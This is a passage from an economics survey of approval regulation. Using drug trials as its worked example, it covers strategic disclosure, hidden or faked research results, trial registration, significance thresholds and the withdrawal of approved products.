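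If the sender says nothing in the first period, it wins adoption 64% of the time in the second. Two favorable signals raise its private belief to 0.92. This is far enough above the 0.72 cutoff that the sender can pool these cases with all those where an unfavorable signal came before a favorable one, and most of those where it came after, and still win adoption. In the first period, a favorable signal puts the sender's belief only 0.03 above the cutoff, so it can pool favorable cases with very few weak ones.

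The best policy depends on how much the sender loses by waiting. If adoption in the second period is worth at least 95.5% as much as adoption in the first, the sender reveals nothing in the first period. If later adoption is worth 60% as much or less, the greedy policy is best. At 80%, the sender uses some of the favorable cases immediately and saves the rest.

A better second signal doesn't always make waiting more attractive. If the second signal reveals the truth, the greedy policy is best at any discount factor. The sender's total chance of adoption is then 0.5/0.72, or about 69%, however many cases it uses in the first period, so it has no reason to delay using any cases.

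Arieli and colleagues show that the best policy is generally for the sender to recommend adoption in each period if its private belief lies in an interval around the cutoff. The sender may hold back its strongest cases because they can offset more weak ones later. The result requires that a sender who is better informed today will also be better informed tomorrow, which is true if the signals are independent given the product's quality.

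### When private learning still leads to openness

In Arieli and colleagues' model, the sender has less to gain from secrecy if its belief moves one step at a time along a fixed set of levels, because the belief then can't jump far past the cutoff. They prove that a sufficiently impatient sender should then be greedy, and that being greedy has the same effect as revealing everything until the belief is one step below the cutoff.

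In the drug example, suppose each result is right 60% of the time. One step below the cutoff, the company's belief is 0.49, and the next result moves it to either 0.59 or 0.39. The company recommends approval after every favorable result and after about five in six of the unfavorable ones, so that a recommendation leaves the receiver's belief at exactly 0.5. With free research and no discounting, this raises the chance of approval from 0.51 under full transparency to 0.6.

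The proof applies only if the company is very impatient. If some sequence of results brings the belief exactly to the cutoff and results are right 60% of the time, the company must value approval one result later at no more than 52% of its value now. In the drug example, no sequence of results brings the belief to exactly 0.5, and the limit falls to 8%. The limit is lower because a step from 0.39 to 0.49 brings a weak case 12 times closer to the cutoff, so one strong case can cover 12 times as many weak ones after the step. Real companies are far more patient. It is an open question whether a more patient sender who starts with no private information should also be greedy.

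If the sender starts with private information, the greedy policy can be a mistake. Suppose this information puts the probability that the product is good either at 1 or at two small steps below the cutoff. If the sender waits one period, half of the weak cases move one step closer to the cutoff. Pooling them with a certain success can then bring twice as many of them up to the cutoff. Arieli and colleagues show that waiting can beat the greedy policy if the steps are small enough and the discount factor is above about 0.71.

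### Private evidence and deadlines

These results suggest that the most important factor is the sender's informational lead, which is the evidence it has seen and the receiver hasn't. Without a lead, the sender can only slow the evidence down or stop it, and in Escudé and Sinander's model, even a sender who discounts the future never gains by slowing it down. But however large the lead, garbling is useless if evidence arrives in tiny steps and every month costs the same, because of Urgun and Whitmeyer's bound on average time.

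Blurring the evidence becomes valuable when results come in large steps or time is short. Large steps push the receiver's belief above the level needed for approval, and the company can use the excess to get weaker cases approved by reporting them together with stronger ones. A deadline ends some open trials that would have succeeded later, and the company can still win some of those approvals by reporting only a summary.

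Impatience has a weaker effect. Urgun and Whitmeyer's theorem doesn't cover discounting, under which each further year of delay reduces the payoff by less than the one before. In the drug example with free research and a 5% discount rate, open research is worth 0.56 to the company. A single pass-or-fail announcement, made at the best time of about three years, is worth only 0.48. Open research does better because it wins some approvals early, and an impatient company values those most. A more elaborate reporting rule might do better than a single announcement, but neither paper shows whether it could beat open research.

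## What if the sender knows more, or can hide bad results?

In the drug example, the company and the receiver start with the same belief and learn from the same results. A real company has usually tested its drug in the laboratory and on animals before the first clinical trial, so it may start out knowing more than the receiver. It may also run studies it never publishes.

### Applying early as a signal

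*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) studies a firm that has private knowledge of its product and chooses how long to test it before applying for approval. The firm can run up to two experiments, each of which succeeds or fails, and the results are public. After each experiment, the firm can apply, continue or withdraw. Experiments and applications both cost money. The firm's benefit from approval equals the product's quality, which is the probability that an experiment succeeds. The regulator wants to approve only products above some minimum quality.

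Suppose the firm's private knowledge is equivalent to ten earlier experiments, of which two succeeded if the firm is strong and one if it is weak. One firm in five is strong, and the regulator's minimum is 0.22.

| Public results | Expected quality, strong firm | Expected quality, weak firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One success | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| One success, one failure | 0.25 | 0.17 |
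| Two successes | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A strong firm deserves approval after one success, while a weak firm needs two. But if only strong firms applied after one success, the regulator would approve them all, and weak firms would start applying too. If every firm with one success applied, the average quality would be 0.21, and the regulator would reject them all.

In equilibrium, strong firms apply immediately after a first success, and so do 69% of weak firms. The average quality of these applications is then 0.22, which makes the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting them. The regulator approves at the rate that makes weak firms indifferent between applying and testing again. That rate is 60% if an application costs 0.08 and an experiment costs 0.001.

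The regulator can now learn about a firm from when it applies. A firm that tests again after a success must be weak, since a strong one would have applied. If its second experiment fails, the regulator never approves it. A firm whose first experiment fails and whose second succeeds has the same overall record, but the regulator approves it 55% of the time. Strong firms always continue after a failure, while three-quarters of weak ones withdraw. In Wald's problem, the order of the results wouldn't matter. Carpenter and Ting (2004) therefore warn in *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, an earlier version of the model, that standard models of research spending can mislead when a firm needs a regulator's approval.

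The cost of applying makes an application more credible. If applying costs 0.05 instead of 0.08, the regulator can approve only 47% of early applications without attracting more weak firms. When experiments are expensive, a weak firm with one success is more tempted to skip the second experiment and apply, so the regulator has to approve early applications less often. But a firm that has paid for a second experiment after a failure is more credible, so the regulator approves late applications more often.

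Carpenter and Ting associate low research costs with large firms. Their model therefore predicts that the regulator approves more bad products from large firms after short research, and more from small firms after long research.

With the numbers used here, there is also an equilibrium in which the regulator rejects every application made after a single experiment. Strong firms then have to run a second experiment even though the first one was good enough.

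### A fast track for confident companies

Before a trial begins, a regulator that can commit to its rules can try to learn what the company knows. McClellan considers a company that is either confident or doubtful about its drug, and a regulator that offers a different approval rule for each type. The regulator would often like to ask a confident company for less new evidence, but if it did only that, a doubtful company would claim to be confident. A deposit that the company loses after bad results might prevent this, but McClellan's regulator can't use payments.

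McClellan's second theorem shows that the best rule for the confident company can be a fast track. The approval threshold starts low and stays fixed while the evidence remains above a failure point. If the evidence falls to that point, the company leaves the fast track and the threshold jumps up. The threshold then falls as the evidence reaches new lows, much as it does for companies without private knowledge. A company that admits its doubts gets a falling threshold from the start.

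Suppose a confident company believes its drug has a 0.6 probability of being good, and a doubtful company believes the probability is 0.3. On the fast track, the regulator approves the drug if new evidence doubles the odds that it is good, and the fast track ends if new evidence halves them. If a company claims to be confident, the regulator's belief starts at 0.6, and the regulator approves the drug if that belief reaches 0.75. If the belief falls to 0.43 first, the approval threshold rises to 0.90. The table uses the research cost from the drug example, without discounting.

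| | Confident company | Doubtful company that claims to be confident |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief at the start | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance of failing the fast track | 47% | 57% |
| Own belief after failing | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Value of continuing after the jump | at least 0.04 | 0 |

The jump in the threshold hurts both companies, but the doubtful one knows that it is more likely to face the jump. This is why the regulator raises the threshold only after bad results. Rejecting every drug that fails the fast track would not deter the doubtful company any further, since that company already expects to gain nothing by continuing. Rejection would also end research on the confident company's drug if it fails the fast track.

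The threat of a jump may still be too weak to keep the doubtful company honest. In this example, the fast track is worth 0.37 to that company, more than the 0.35 it would get under informer authority. The regulator would have to make the fast track stricter or offer the doubtful company something equally generous. The second would mean approving some drugs at beliefs below 0.5. McClellan finds that the optimal rule for a doubtful company can include such approvals. The regulator expects them to do harm, so it must be able to commit to them in advance.

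A fast track isn't always the best choice. McClellan's full result holds only if the confident company is confident enough, and for some parameters that company's threshold is higher than the doubtful company's throughout. If even the doubtful company starts above the regulator's myopic cutoff, the confident company's initial threshold is never higher than the doubtful company's.

Private knowledge also affects who should pay for trials. Expensive research always hurts the regulator when both sides know the same things, because the company gives up sooner. When the company knows more, expensive research can help by discouraging doubtful companies from posing as confident ones. McClellan sees this as a reason to make companies pay for their own trials. The regulator also does better when the company knows exactly how good its drug is than when the company knows no more than the regulator,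 because a company that knows its drug is bad quits sooner.

### Reporting the better of two trials

Suppose now that the company starts with no private knowledge but runs its trials in secret. It can hide a result but can't alter one. The prior is 0.3, the receiver's cutoff is 0.5, and each trial gives the right answer 80% of the time.

A favorable result from a single trial would raise the receiver's belief to 0.63. But suppose the company runs a second trial whenever the first is unfavorable, and reports only the better result. A good drug gets at least one favorable result with probability $1-0.2^2=0.96$, and a bad drug with probability $1-0.8^2=0.36$. The correct belief after a favorable report is therefore

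$$\frac{0.3\times0.96}{0.3\times0.96+0.7\times0.36}\approx0.53.$$

The next table shows what happens to 100 drugs if the company stops at its first favorable result.

| Most trials the company will run | Good drugs with a favorable report | Bad drugs with a favorable report | Correct belief after the report | Receiver's total payoff from approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 14 | 0.63 | +10 |
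| 2 | 29 | 25 | 0.53 | +4 |
| 3 | 30 | 34 | 0.47 | −4 |
| No limit | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | −40 |

With up to two trials, the receiver still approves, and the company wins 54 approvals instead of 38. With up to three, a receiver that understands what the company is doing rejects every drug.

The number of trials the company runs depends on their cost. The next trial has a 26% chance of success after one failure and a 22% chance after two. The chance never falls below 20%, because even a bad drug passes one trial in five. A company that expects a single favorable report to win approval will therefore run up to two trials if each costs between 22% and 26% of the value of approval. If a trial costs less than 20%, the company continues until it succeeds, so its report gives no information about the drug.

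When a sender can hide bad results, the receiver can ask for more than one favorable result. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, discuss two earlier models of such private research. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study how many favorable results a sender must present, and use their model to justify restrictions on scientific methods. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) also let the sender design its experiments, and find equilibria that differ in how accurate those experiments are.

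### When the receiver can infer what is missing

If the receiver can see that the company ran two trials, hiding one of the results is pointless. A company that reports one favorable result and withholds the other must be withholding a failure. The two results cancel, so the belief returns to 0.3 and the receiver rejects the drug.

If the receiver can't see how many trials the company ran, a single favorable result could be a first-trial success or a success that followed a failure. Of the 54 drugs with a favorable report, 38 succeeded in the first trial, and the company stopped there. The other 16 failed first and then succeeded. The correct belief is 0.63 for the 38 drugs and 0.30 for the 16, but a company that succeeded in the first trial can't prove that it ran only one. The receiver therefore has to hold the average belief, 0.53, for all 54.

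This problem arises because the company decides whether to continue after seeing each result. If it fixed the number of trials in advance, a receiver that knew the company's costs and benefits could work out that number and assume that any missing result was unfavorable. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) finds that a sender can then end up disclosing everything, even though the receiver can't observe its research effort. The sender also has to do more research than it would if its effort were observed, which leaves it worse off. For example, if the receiver expects ten trials, a company that ran only eight can't show that it isn't hiding two failures.

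Felgenhauer and Xu point out a weakness in this argument. Suppose a company plans ten trials and the first six fail, so that it can no longer persuade the receiver. It has no reason to pay for the other four, since nobody will know whether it ran them. If the number of trials depends on the results in this way, the receiver generally can't deduce that number, even knowing the company's plan.

*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) studies a sender whose test sometimes produces no evidence, so the sender can hide a bad result by claiming there was none. If the test often produces nothing, the sender chooses a pass/fail test. As the test produces evidence more often, the pass mark either steadily rises or steadily falls, depending on whether the sender acquires evidence openly or covertly.

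### When secrecy helps the receiver

A company that cares somewhat about safety may run tests in private that it would not run in public. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies this possibility for a drug already on sale. The company and the regulator would both withdraw a drug they knew to be unsafe, but the regulator requires a higher probability of safety to keep it on the market. Tests are free until a deadline. Each test may prove the drug safe, prove it unsafe, or find nothing. Proof arrives faster for safe drugs, so finding nothing makes it slightly less likely that the drug is safe.

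Suppose 60 of 100 drugs are safe. By the deadline, testing would prove 45 of the safe drugs safe and 20 of the unsafe drugs unsafe. Of the 35 drugs without a result, 15 (43%) would be safe. The regulator keeps a drug if the probability that it is safe is at least 60%, so without any tests it would keep all 100. The company would keep a drug if that probability were above 20%.

If test results are public, the company doesn't test. It would like to withdraw the 20 drugs that testing would show to be unsafe, but if it tested, the regulator would also withdraw the 35 drugs without a result. All 100 drugs therefore stay on sale, including 40 unsafe ones.

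If tests are private, the company runs them all, discloses the 20 results that prove a drug is unsafe, and says nothing about the other 80 drugs. The regulator keeps those 80 on the market because 60 of them (75%) are safe. Both sides are better off because 20 unsafe drugs leave the market and no safe ones do.

Secrecy hurts the regulator when the company is more cautious. A company with a standard of 0.4 cares enough about unsafe drugs to test even in public. The table compares the outcomes. The regulator's standard of 0.6 means that keeping an unsafe drug is 1.5 times as bad for the regulator as withdrawing a safe one.

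| Company's standard | Test results | Unsafe drugs kept | Safe drugs withdrawn | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Public | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | Private | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.4 | Public | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.4 | Private | 20 | 0 | 30 |

Herresthal shows that when secrecy helps the regulator, occasional inspection helps even more. If the regulator sees the company's full record with probability 0.5, the company with a standard of 0.2 is still just willing to test, and the regulator's average loss falls to 22.5.

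Hidden testing benefits both the company and the regulator only if they disagree strongly about safety and the regulator is already inclined to keep the drug. The company must also have some interest in withdrawing an unsafe drug. Herresthal notes that if the company wanted to sell every drug regardless of safety, as it does in Henry and Ottaviani's model, hidden and public testing would give the same payoffs. The result therefore fits studies of drugs already on sale better than first approvals, particularly if a company fears lawsuits over a dangerous product.

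The benefit of secrecy also depends on how the regulator interprets silence. In another equilibrium, the regulator withdraws any drug the company says nothing about, so secrecy brings no gain. If delay hurts the company, it would also publish proof of safety at once, so continued silence would look suspicious. Herresthal argues that the regulator can still avoid reading silence as a bad sign in that case if evidence comes gradually instead of as conclusive proof.

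### Selected patients and faked results

A company that has to publish a trial can still influence the result by choosing who takes part. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) cites work by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) on researchers who select the people in a trial or decide which of them get the treatment. The results of such a trial are biased but informative.

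To illustrate with the earlier calculation, suppose the company has preliminary results from two hospitals, each right 80% of the time, and reports only the better one. At a prior of 0.3, the receiver's payoff is 4 per 100 drugs, compared with 10 if the company reported a hospital chosen at random. At a prior of 0.7, selection raises the payoff from 50 to 56 if the receiver still requires a favorable report. A selected report can be more useful than a random one because it draws on two results. At the higher prior, the receiver's main concern is to avoid rejecting good drugs, and a good drug rarely does badly at both hospitals.

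A faked result, by contrast, contains no information about the drug. Felgenhauer and Xu ask how strict a standard of evidence should be when researchers can fake their results. In their model, the receiver accepts any favorable result from an experiment of the required accuracy. The researcher can run such an experiment or fake its result, and the main drawback of faking is the risk of punishment.

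Take a claim that is true with probability 0.3 and a researcher who gains 1 from acceptance whether or not the claim is true. An honest experiment costs 0.1 and faking costs 0.7. If the researcher can run only one experiment, and it is right with probability $\pi$, their expected payoff from running it is

$$0.3\pi+0.7(1-\pi)-0.1=0.6-0.4\pi.$$

Faking gives the researcher a payoff of 0.3, so the researcher is honest only if $\pi$ is at most 0.75. At a standard of 0.75, the receiver makes the right decision 75% of the time. At any higher standard, the researcher fakes the result, and the receiver is right only 30% of the time. If faking were impossible, the best standard would be complete accuracy.

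Felgenhauer and Xu prove that the standard that maximises the quality of decisions is never higher for methods that researchers can fake than for methods they can't. They relate this to Henry and Ottaviani's result that a lenient threshold encourages research. But the receiver in Felgenhauer and Xu's model, unlike a Bayesian one, doesn't adjust its belief for the possibility of fraud.

### Should companies have to register their trials?

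If companies had to register every trial in advance and publish its result, the receiver would know if any results were missing. In the two-trial example, a favorable second trial after a failed first one would no longer win approval. The company would get 38 approvals instead of 54, and the receiver's payoff would rise from 4 to 10. If trials are cheap, registration can help the company too. Without it, a single favorable report doesn't persuade the receiver, because the company could have run any number of trials to get it.

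Registration can backfire if researchers respond by faking results. Felgenhauer compares a researcher who can repeat experiments privately with one who must register and can run only one experiment. Both can fake a result. In the paper's numerical example, the claim is true with probability 0.5, and each experiment is right 80% of the time. Running an experiment reduces the researcher's payoff by 0.15, and faking a result reduces it by 0.75. The researcher gains 1 from publishing a true claim and 0.7 from publishing a false one. The journal gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses 1 from publishing a false one.

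| Rule | What the researcher does | Journal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No registration | Runs up to four experiments, then gives up | 0.20 |
| Registration, faking impossible | Runs one experiment | 0.30 |
| Registration, faking possible | Runs one experiment and fakes the result if it fails | 0 |

Without registration, the researcher tries again after a first failure because that is more attractive than faking. After several failures, the claim is so likely to be false that faking is no longer worthwhile. With registration, the researcher can't try again after the first failure but still thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, so faking is slightly better than giving up.

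The researcher gains only 0.01 from faking at that point. If faking cost 0.77 instead of 0.75, the researcher would give up after the first failure, and registration would raise the journal's payoff from 0.20 to 0.30. Registration therefore works much better alongside effective checks for fraud. Felgenhauer also cites Libgober (2020), in which the receiver may prefer researchers to register only some aspects of an experiment. Researchers then have to make up for suspicion about the hidden aspects by doing better on the visible ones.

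Henry raises a different objection to compulsory disclosure, which applies even if nobody hides anything. When others can't observe how much research a company does, the company may do extra research to prove its honesty, and this research can benefit society. Compulsory disclosure removes that reason for extra research and can therefore lower welfare. The argument for compulsory disclosure is stronger in the cases Henry identifies where the company does withhold evidence.

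For drugs already on sale, Herresthal predicts that registries will improve decisions if the company's safety standard is close to the regulator's, but may harm both the company and the regulator if the company's standard is much lower, because the company can avoid unwelcome results by not testing. In the example, a regulator that could require both testing and publication would reduce its loss to 15, whatever the company's standard. But Herresthal notes that companies often fail to carry out the studies regulators request after approval, and that critics say regulators lack the power to force them.

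## How should a regulator set its rule when trials are costly and approval can be reversed?

Registration and inspection determine which results a regulator sees. A company's decision to run a trial depends on what it earns from approval, how likely approval is, and how long the approval lasts. The models discussed so far mostly took the company's benefit as given and treated approval as final.

### What the price of the drug changes

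Henry and Ottaviani extend their model with a price that patients pay the company for an approved drug. Patients, or doctors acting for them, are the receiver. In the earlier welfare comparison, approval was worth 0.5 to the company. If that is the price, patients gain 1.5 from a good drug and lose 0.5 from a bad one, before paying. The price only moves money from patients to the company, so it doesn't change which thresholds are best for the two together.

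At a higher price, the company has more to gain, so it gives up later. Patients have more to lose from a bad drug, so their myopic cutoff rises. The table uses the research cost from the earlier example, a prior of 0.3 and no discounting.

| Price | Patients' myopic cutoff | Patients' best announced threshold | Total under informer authority | Total under evaluator commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
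| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

When the drug is cheap, patients accept weak evidence under informer authority, so letting them announce a stricter threshold is better. When the drug is expensive, the price already makes them cautious, and raising the threshold further mainly discourages research. Henry and Ottaviani prove that there is always a price above which informer authority gives the larger total. In the example, that price is about 0.24. At a price of about 0.61, informer authority achieves exactly what a planner would choose.

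These results assume that the price is fixed before research begins, for example by negotiation with a government agency. If the company could set the price when it applies, it would charge patients the full value of the drug to them. It would then receive the whole social gain and do the right amount of research under any regime. If patients could set the price at that point, they would pay as little as possible, and the company, expecting this, would do no research.

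### When a regulator should leave the decision to others

A regulator that maximises total welfare counts the company's profit as well as patients' gains, so its myopic cutoff in the example is only 0.25. Such a low cutoff can make the regulator a poor judge under informer authority.

Suppose a drug has a prior of 0.2 and a price of 0.5. If the regulator decides, the company does research until the belief reaches 0.25 and then applies. Approval at that belief is worth nothing to society, so society loses the cost of the research, about 0.04 on average. If patients decide, the company has to raise the belief to 0.5, and the total gain is about 0.06. For a drug with a prior of 0.3, the regulator would approve at once, for a total gain of 0.10, while leaving the decision to patients gives 0.17.

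Delegation stops being useful when the price is too high. In the example with a prior of 0.3, patients facing a price above about 1.4 would want to be more than 95% sure, and immediate approval by the regulator would be better. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that this logic fits the early twentieth century, when American drug regulation relied largely on the doctors' association. A regulator that can commit to a threshold has no reason to delegate, because it can announce whatever threshold it wants patients to apply.

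The best threshold to announce is sometimes a strict one. A receiver that gets research for free always wants more of it, but a welfare-minded regulator also counts what the research costs. In the example, the regulator wants the company to give up when the belief falls to 0.10 and apply when it reaches 0.55. At a price of 0.8, a company facing a threshold of 0.55 keeps testing until the belief falls to 0.08. It would therefore test a drug with a prior of 0.09, although society would be better off without the trial. The regulator can prevent this trial by announcing a threshold above about 0.60.

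For more promising drugs, the company does too little research when the price is below 0.61, so the regulator should announce a lower threshold than it would apply without commitment. When the price is above 0.61, the regulator should announce a higher one.

Henry and Ottaviani compare blocking unpromising trials with the FDA's power to put a trial on hold before it begins. The FDA used this power on 8.9% of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, and later allowed half of the trials it had put on hold to go ahead. Henry and Ottaviani's example of excessive testing is cancer immunotherapy, where about 1,000 trials competed for patients in 2017.

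### The threshold also decides who applies

A regulator needs a prior belief to calculate these thresholds. Many regulators instead apply a statistical test. They calculate a p-value, the probability that an ineffective drug would produce results at least as good as the ones observed, and approve the drug if the p-value is below a fixed level such as 5%. At that level, an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time.

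That figure doesn't reveal how many approved drugs are ineffective, because this also depends on how many ineffective drugs companies submit. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, studies a company that knows whether its drug works and has to pay for a trial. Let the trial cost $C$, let approval bring a profit of $R$ before that cost, and let an ineffective drug pass with probability $\alpha$. A company with an ineffective drug expects to make $\alpha R - C$, so it stays out if

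$$\alpha < \frac{C}{R}.$$

Suppose a trial costs \$15 million and approval brings \$100 million. A company that knows its drug is useless breaks even if the test passes 15% of useless drugs. If the test passes 5%, the company expects to lose \$10 million and doesn't run the trial. If it passes 20%, every company with a useless drug expects to gain \$5 million by running one. A small change in the pass rate around 15% can therefore cause a large change in the number of bad approvals.

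A stricter test than this also rejects some drugs that work. Suppose the trial's estimate of the drug's effect is normally distributed around the true effect. The table gives effects in standard errors of that estimate.

| Test level | Smallest effect for which a trial pays | Chance of approval for a drug with an effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 64% |
| 15% | 0 | 83% |
| 30% | −0.51 | 93% |

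At 15%, companies test every drug that helps patients and none that harms them. At 5%, they don't test drugs with small benefits, and at 30%, they test some drugs that are slightly harmful.

Tetenov proves that a test at the break-even level protects a regulator that doesn't know how many bad drugs companies might propose. If bad drugs stay out, the regulator at worst gains nothing. With any more lenient test, it can expect a loss from some of the submitted drugs. If a regulator does have a prior, its rule approaches the break-even test as the share of bad proposals approaches 100%.

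The argument also offers a reason why standard tests favor rejection so strongly. If the set of proposed drugs were fixed, a regulator minimizing its maximum regret would use a 5% test only if it weighted harm from bad approvals about 102 times as heavily as benefits lost through rejections. With a weight of three, it would use a 34% test. Deterrence can justify a strict test without such extreme preferences.

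*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the break-even level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before approval. This suggests that a 5% test is stricter than deterrence requires for an average drug. But if approval is worth \$1 billion and the trial still costs \$15 million, the break-even level is 1.5%, and companies can expect to profit from testing useless drugs even at the 5% level. No single level suits both cases. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suspect that regulators use 5% everywhere because they can't find out companies' true costs and profits. They propose a welfare minimum instead, which in their calibrated simulations cuts the expected number of patients by more than 48% compared with conventional trials that achieve the same welfare.

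### What a company's decision to run a trial reveals

Companies are rarely certain whether their drug works. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), Bates and colleagues consider a company with private beliefs about its drug and a regulator that can learn something about those beliefs from the company's willingness to pay for a trial.

With the numbers above, a company runs a trial only if it thinks it has at least a 15% chance of passing. If the test level is 5%, the chance that the drug is ineffective and still passes is at most 5%. So if the company's beliefs are accurate, at most a third of the drugs that pass are ineffective. In general the share is at most $\alpha R/C$, which the regulator can calculate without a prior of its own. A 1% test would lower the limit to about 7%.

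*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the analysis to companies that care about risk and don't know how much profit approval will bring. A company that dislikes risk might need a 25% chance of passing before it pays for the trial. At most a fifth of the drugs that pass a 5% test would then be ineffective.

Companies also choose how large a trial to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Chen, Hossain and Chen) shows that a company whose drug is worse than existing treatments picks the smallest trial the rules allow, because adding patients raises the cost and makes the drug less likely to pass by chance. The relevant $C$ is therefore the cost of that trial, and a regulator can deter bad drugs by raising the minimum size as well as by tightening the test.

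Chen and colleagues identify a critical significance level, at which a company with a drug exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even on a trial. Below this level, only companies with better drugs run trials, so a higher, more lenient level brings in more good drugs and no bad ones. A regulator should therefore never set its level below the critical one. Above it, leniency still saves good drugs but also lets in bad ones, and the best level depends on how the regulator weighs the two errors. For three major drug categories, they find that the usual 5% level suits drugs with median revenue fairly well. Drugs with low revenue have a higher critical level, so a uniform 5% level can keep companies from testing effective treatments for rare diseases.

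The same reasoning applies when one trial tests several claims, for example that a drug works for each of ten diseases. Statisticians often require stronger evidence for each claim, because ten tests give ten chances of a lucky result. Whether they should depends on how research costs grow with the number of claims, according to *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus. Suppose approval for each disease is worth \$100 million. If the trial costs \$15 million however many diseases it covers, a company with a useless drug breaks even when its chance of approval is 1.5% for each of the ten diseases, compared with 15% for a single disease. If the trial instead costs \$15 million per disease, the break-even chance stays at 15%.

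### More than a yes or no

A regulator with more options than approval and rejection could also deter companies from seeking approval for useless drugs while letting good ones through more often. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates and colleagues propose a contract that limits the company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. The regulator could limit profit by restricting how widely the company may sell the drug.

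Suppose a trial costs \$15 million, and an ineffective drug produces a strong result 1% of the time and a moderate one 9% of the time. The regulator allows profits of up to \$1 billion after a strong result and \$50 million after a moderate one. A company with an ineffective drug can then expect at most \$10 million from strong results and \$4.5 million from moderate ones. The total is less than the cost of the trial, so the company doesn't run one. If an effective drug produces a strong result half the time, its maker can expect more than \$500 million. If the regulator instead used a single test that ineffective drugs pass 10% of the time, and allowed the same \$1 billion after a pass, every company with an ineffective drug would run a trial, because it could expect up to \$100 million.

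Letting companies stop trials early creates a further problem. If a company checks its p-value after every patient and stops at the first one below 5%, an ineffective drug passes more than 5% of the time. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies such trials. If the company pays for the trial in advance, one cap that would still work is $C$ multiplied by the factor by which the results have raised the odds that the drug is good. For a bad drug, those odds stay the same on average, as in the sequential models, so the cap averages no more than $C$ no matter when the company stops.

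The regulator can also offer a choice of tests at different prices, as in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025). Suppose approval is worth \$100 million. A strict test costs \$5 million and passes 2% of ineffective drugs and 50% of effective ones. A lenient test costs \$30 million and passes 10% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. A company chooses the lenient test if it is at least 77% sure that its drug works, and the strict one if it is between 6% and 77% sure. Less confident companies take neither test. The choice roughly reveals what the company believes, much like McClellan's fast track, but here the company pays more money for the lenient test.

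### Approving first and learning later

This report has so far treated approval as final. If a regulator can withdraw a drug, it may be better off approving one that it expects to do harm.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study this in two periods. Suppose a good drug brings society a net benefit of 1 a year and a bad one a net loss of 1, and the prior is 0.3. A year of use reveals which it is, and the drug would then stay on sale for five more years. The first year has an expected value of −0.4. A good drug then brings another 5, which is worth 1.5 on average. With probability 0.7 the regulator has to withdraw a bad drug, at a cost of $k$. In total, approval is worth

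$$-0.4 + 1.5 - 0.7k = 1.1 - 0.7k,$$

which is positive if $k$ is below about 1.6. If withdrawal costs more than that, the regulator should reject the drug at the start.

The power to withdraw can also deter companies from launching drugs. Suppose the prior is 0.6, withdrawal costs the company 4, and the company earns 0.3 a year. Its expected earnings are 1.2 and its expected cost from withdrawal is 1.6, so it never launches the drug. If the regulator promised never to withdraw it, the company would launch, and society would gain 0.2 a year, or 1.2 over six years. Such a promise is worth making only for products that the regulator expects to be beneficial. A less drastic alternative is to promise to withdraw only very harmful products.

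Companies may also try to make withdrawal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with the approval of American and European authorities and then integrated its systems with WhatsApp's. Closer integration would make a forced separation more expensive. But the threat of reversal can also improve companies' behavior. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages, which reduced misinformation, may have been an attempt to win goodwill.

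### How much testing should come before approval

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani let evidence arrive gradually both before and after a drug is approved. Research before approval costs money but harms no one, while ordinary use after approval provides free evidence but harms patients if the drug is bad. A planner who made every decision would choose three thresholds, for abandoning research, approving the drug and withdrawing it.

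The table gives the approval and withdrawal thresholds for a drug that brings 1 a year if it is good and −1 if it is bad, with a prior probability of 0.3 that it is good. Research costs 0.1 a year, withdrawal is free, the discount rate is 10%, and a trial is as informative as in the earlier examples.

| Learning from use, compared with a trial | Approve at | Withdraw at | Value of approving untested | Value of the best plan |
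|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal impossible | 0.85 | – | −4.0 | 1.2 |
| A quarter as fast | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| As fast | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Four times as fast | 0.31 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The planner should still demand strong evidence before approval if use reveals little about the drug's quality, because the power to withdraw then hardly matters. If use reveals quality four times as fast as a trial, almost no testing is needed before approval. Early provisional approval is therefore better than a stricter initial test when doctors and patients quickly find out whether the drug works, the harm done in the meantime is small compared with the cost and delay of a trial, and the regulator can withdraw the drug cheaply. A drug whose benefits appear only after ten years doesn't meet the first condition, even if patients want it urgently.

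In the third row, the planner withdraws an approved drug when the belief falls to 0.13 but would keep testing an unapproved one until the belief fell to about 0.03. At 0.13, keeping the drug on the market does an expected harm of 0.74 a year, while a trial costs only 0.1.

### Liability, withdrawal and approval

A company left alone would launch its drug immediately and never withdraw it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani compare three ways to prevent this: making the company pay for harm, ordering it to withdraw the drug, and requiring approval before launch.

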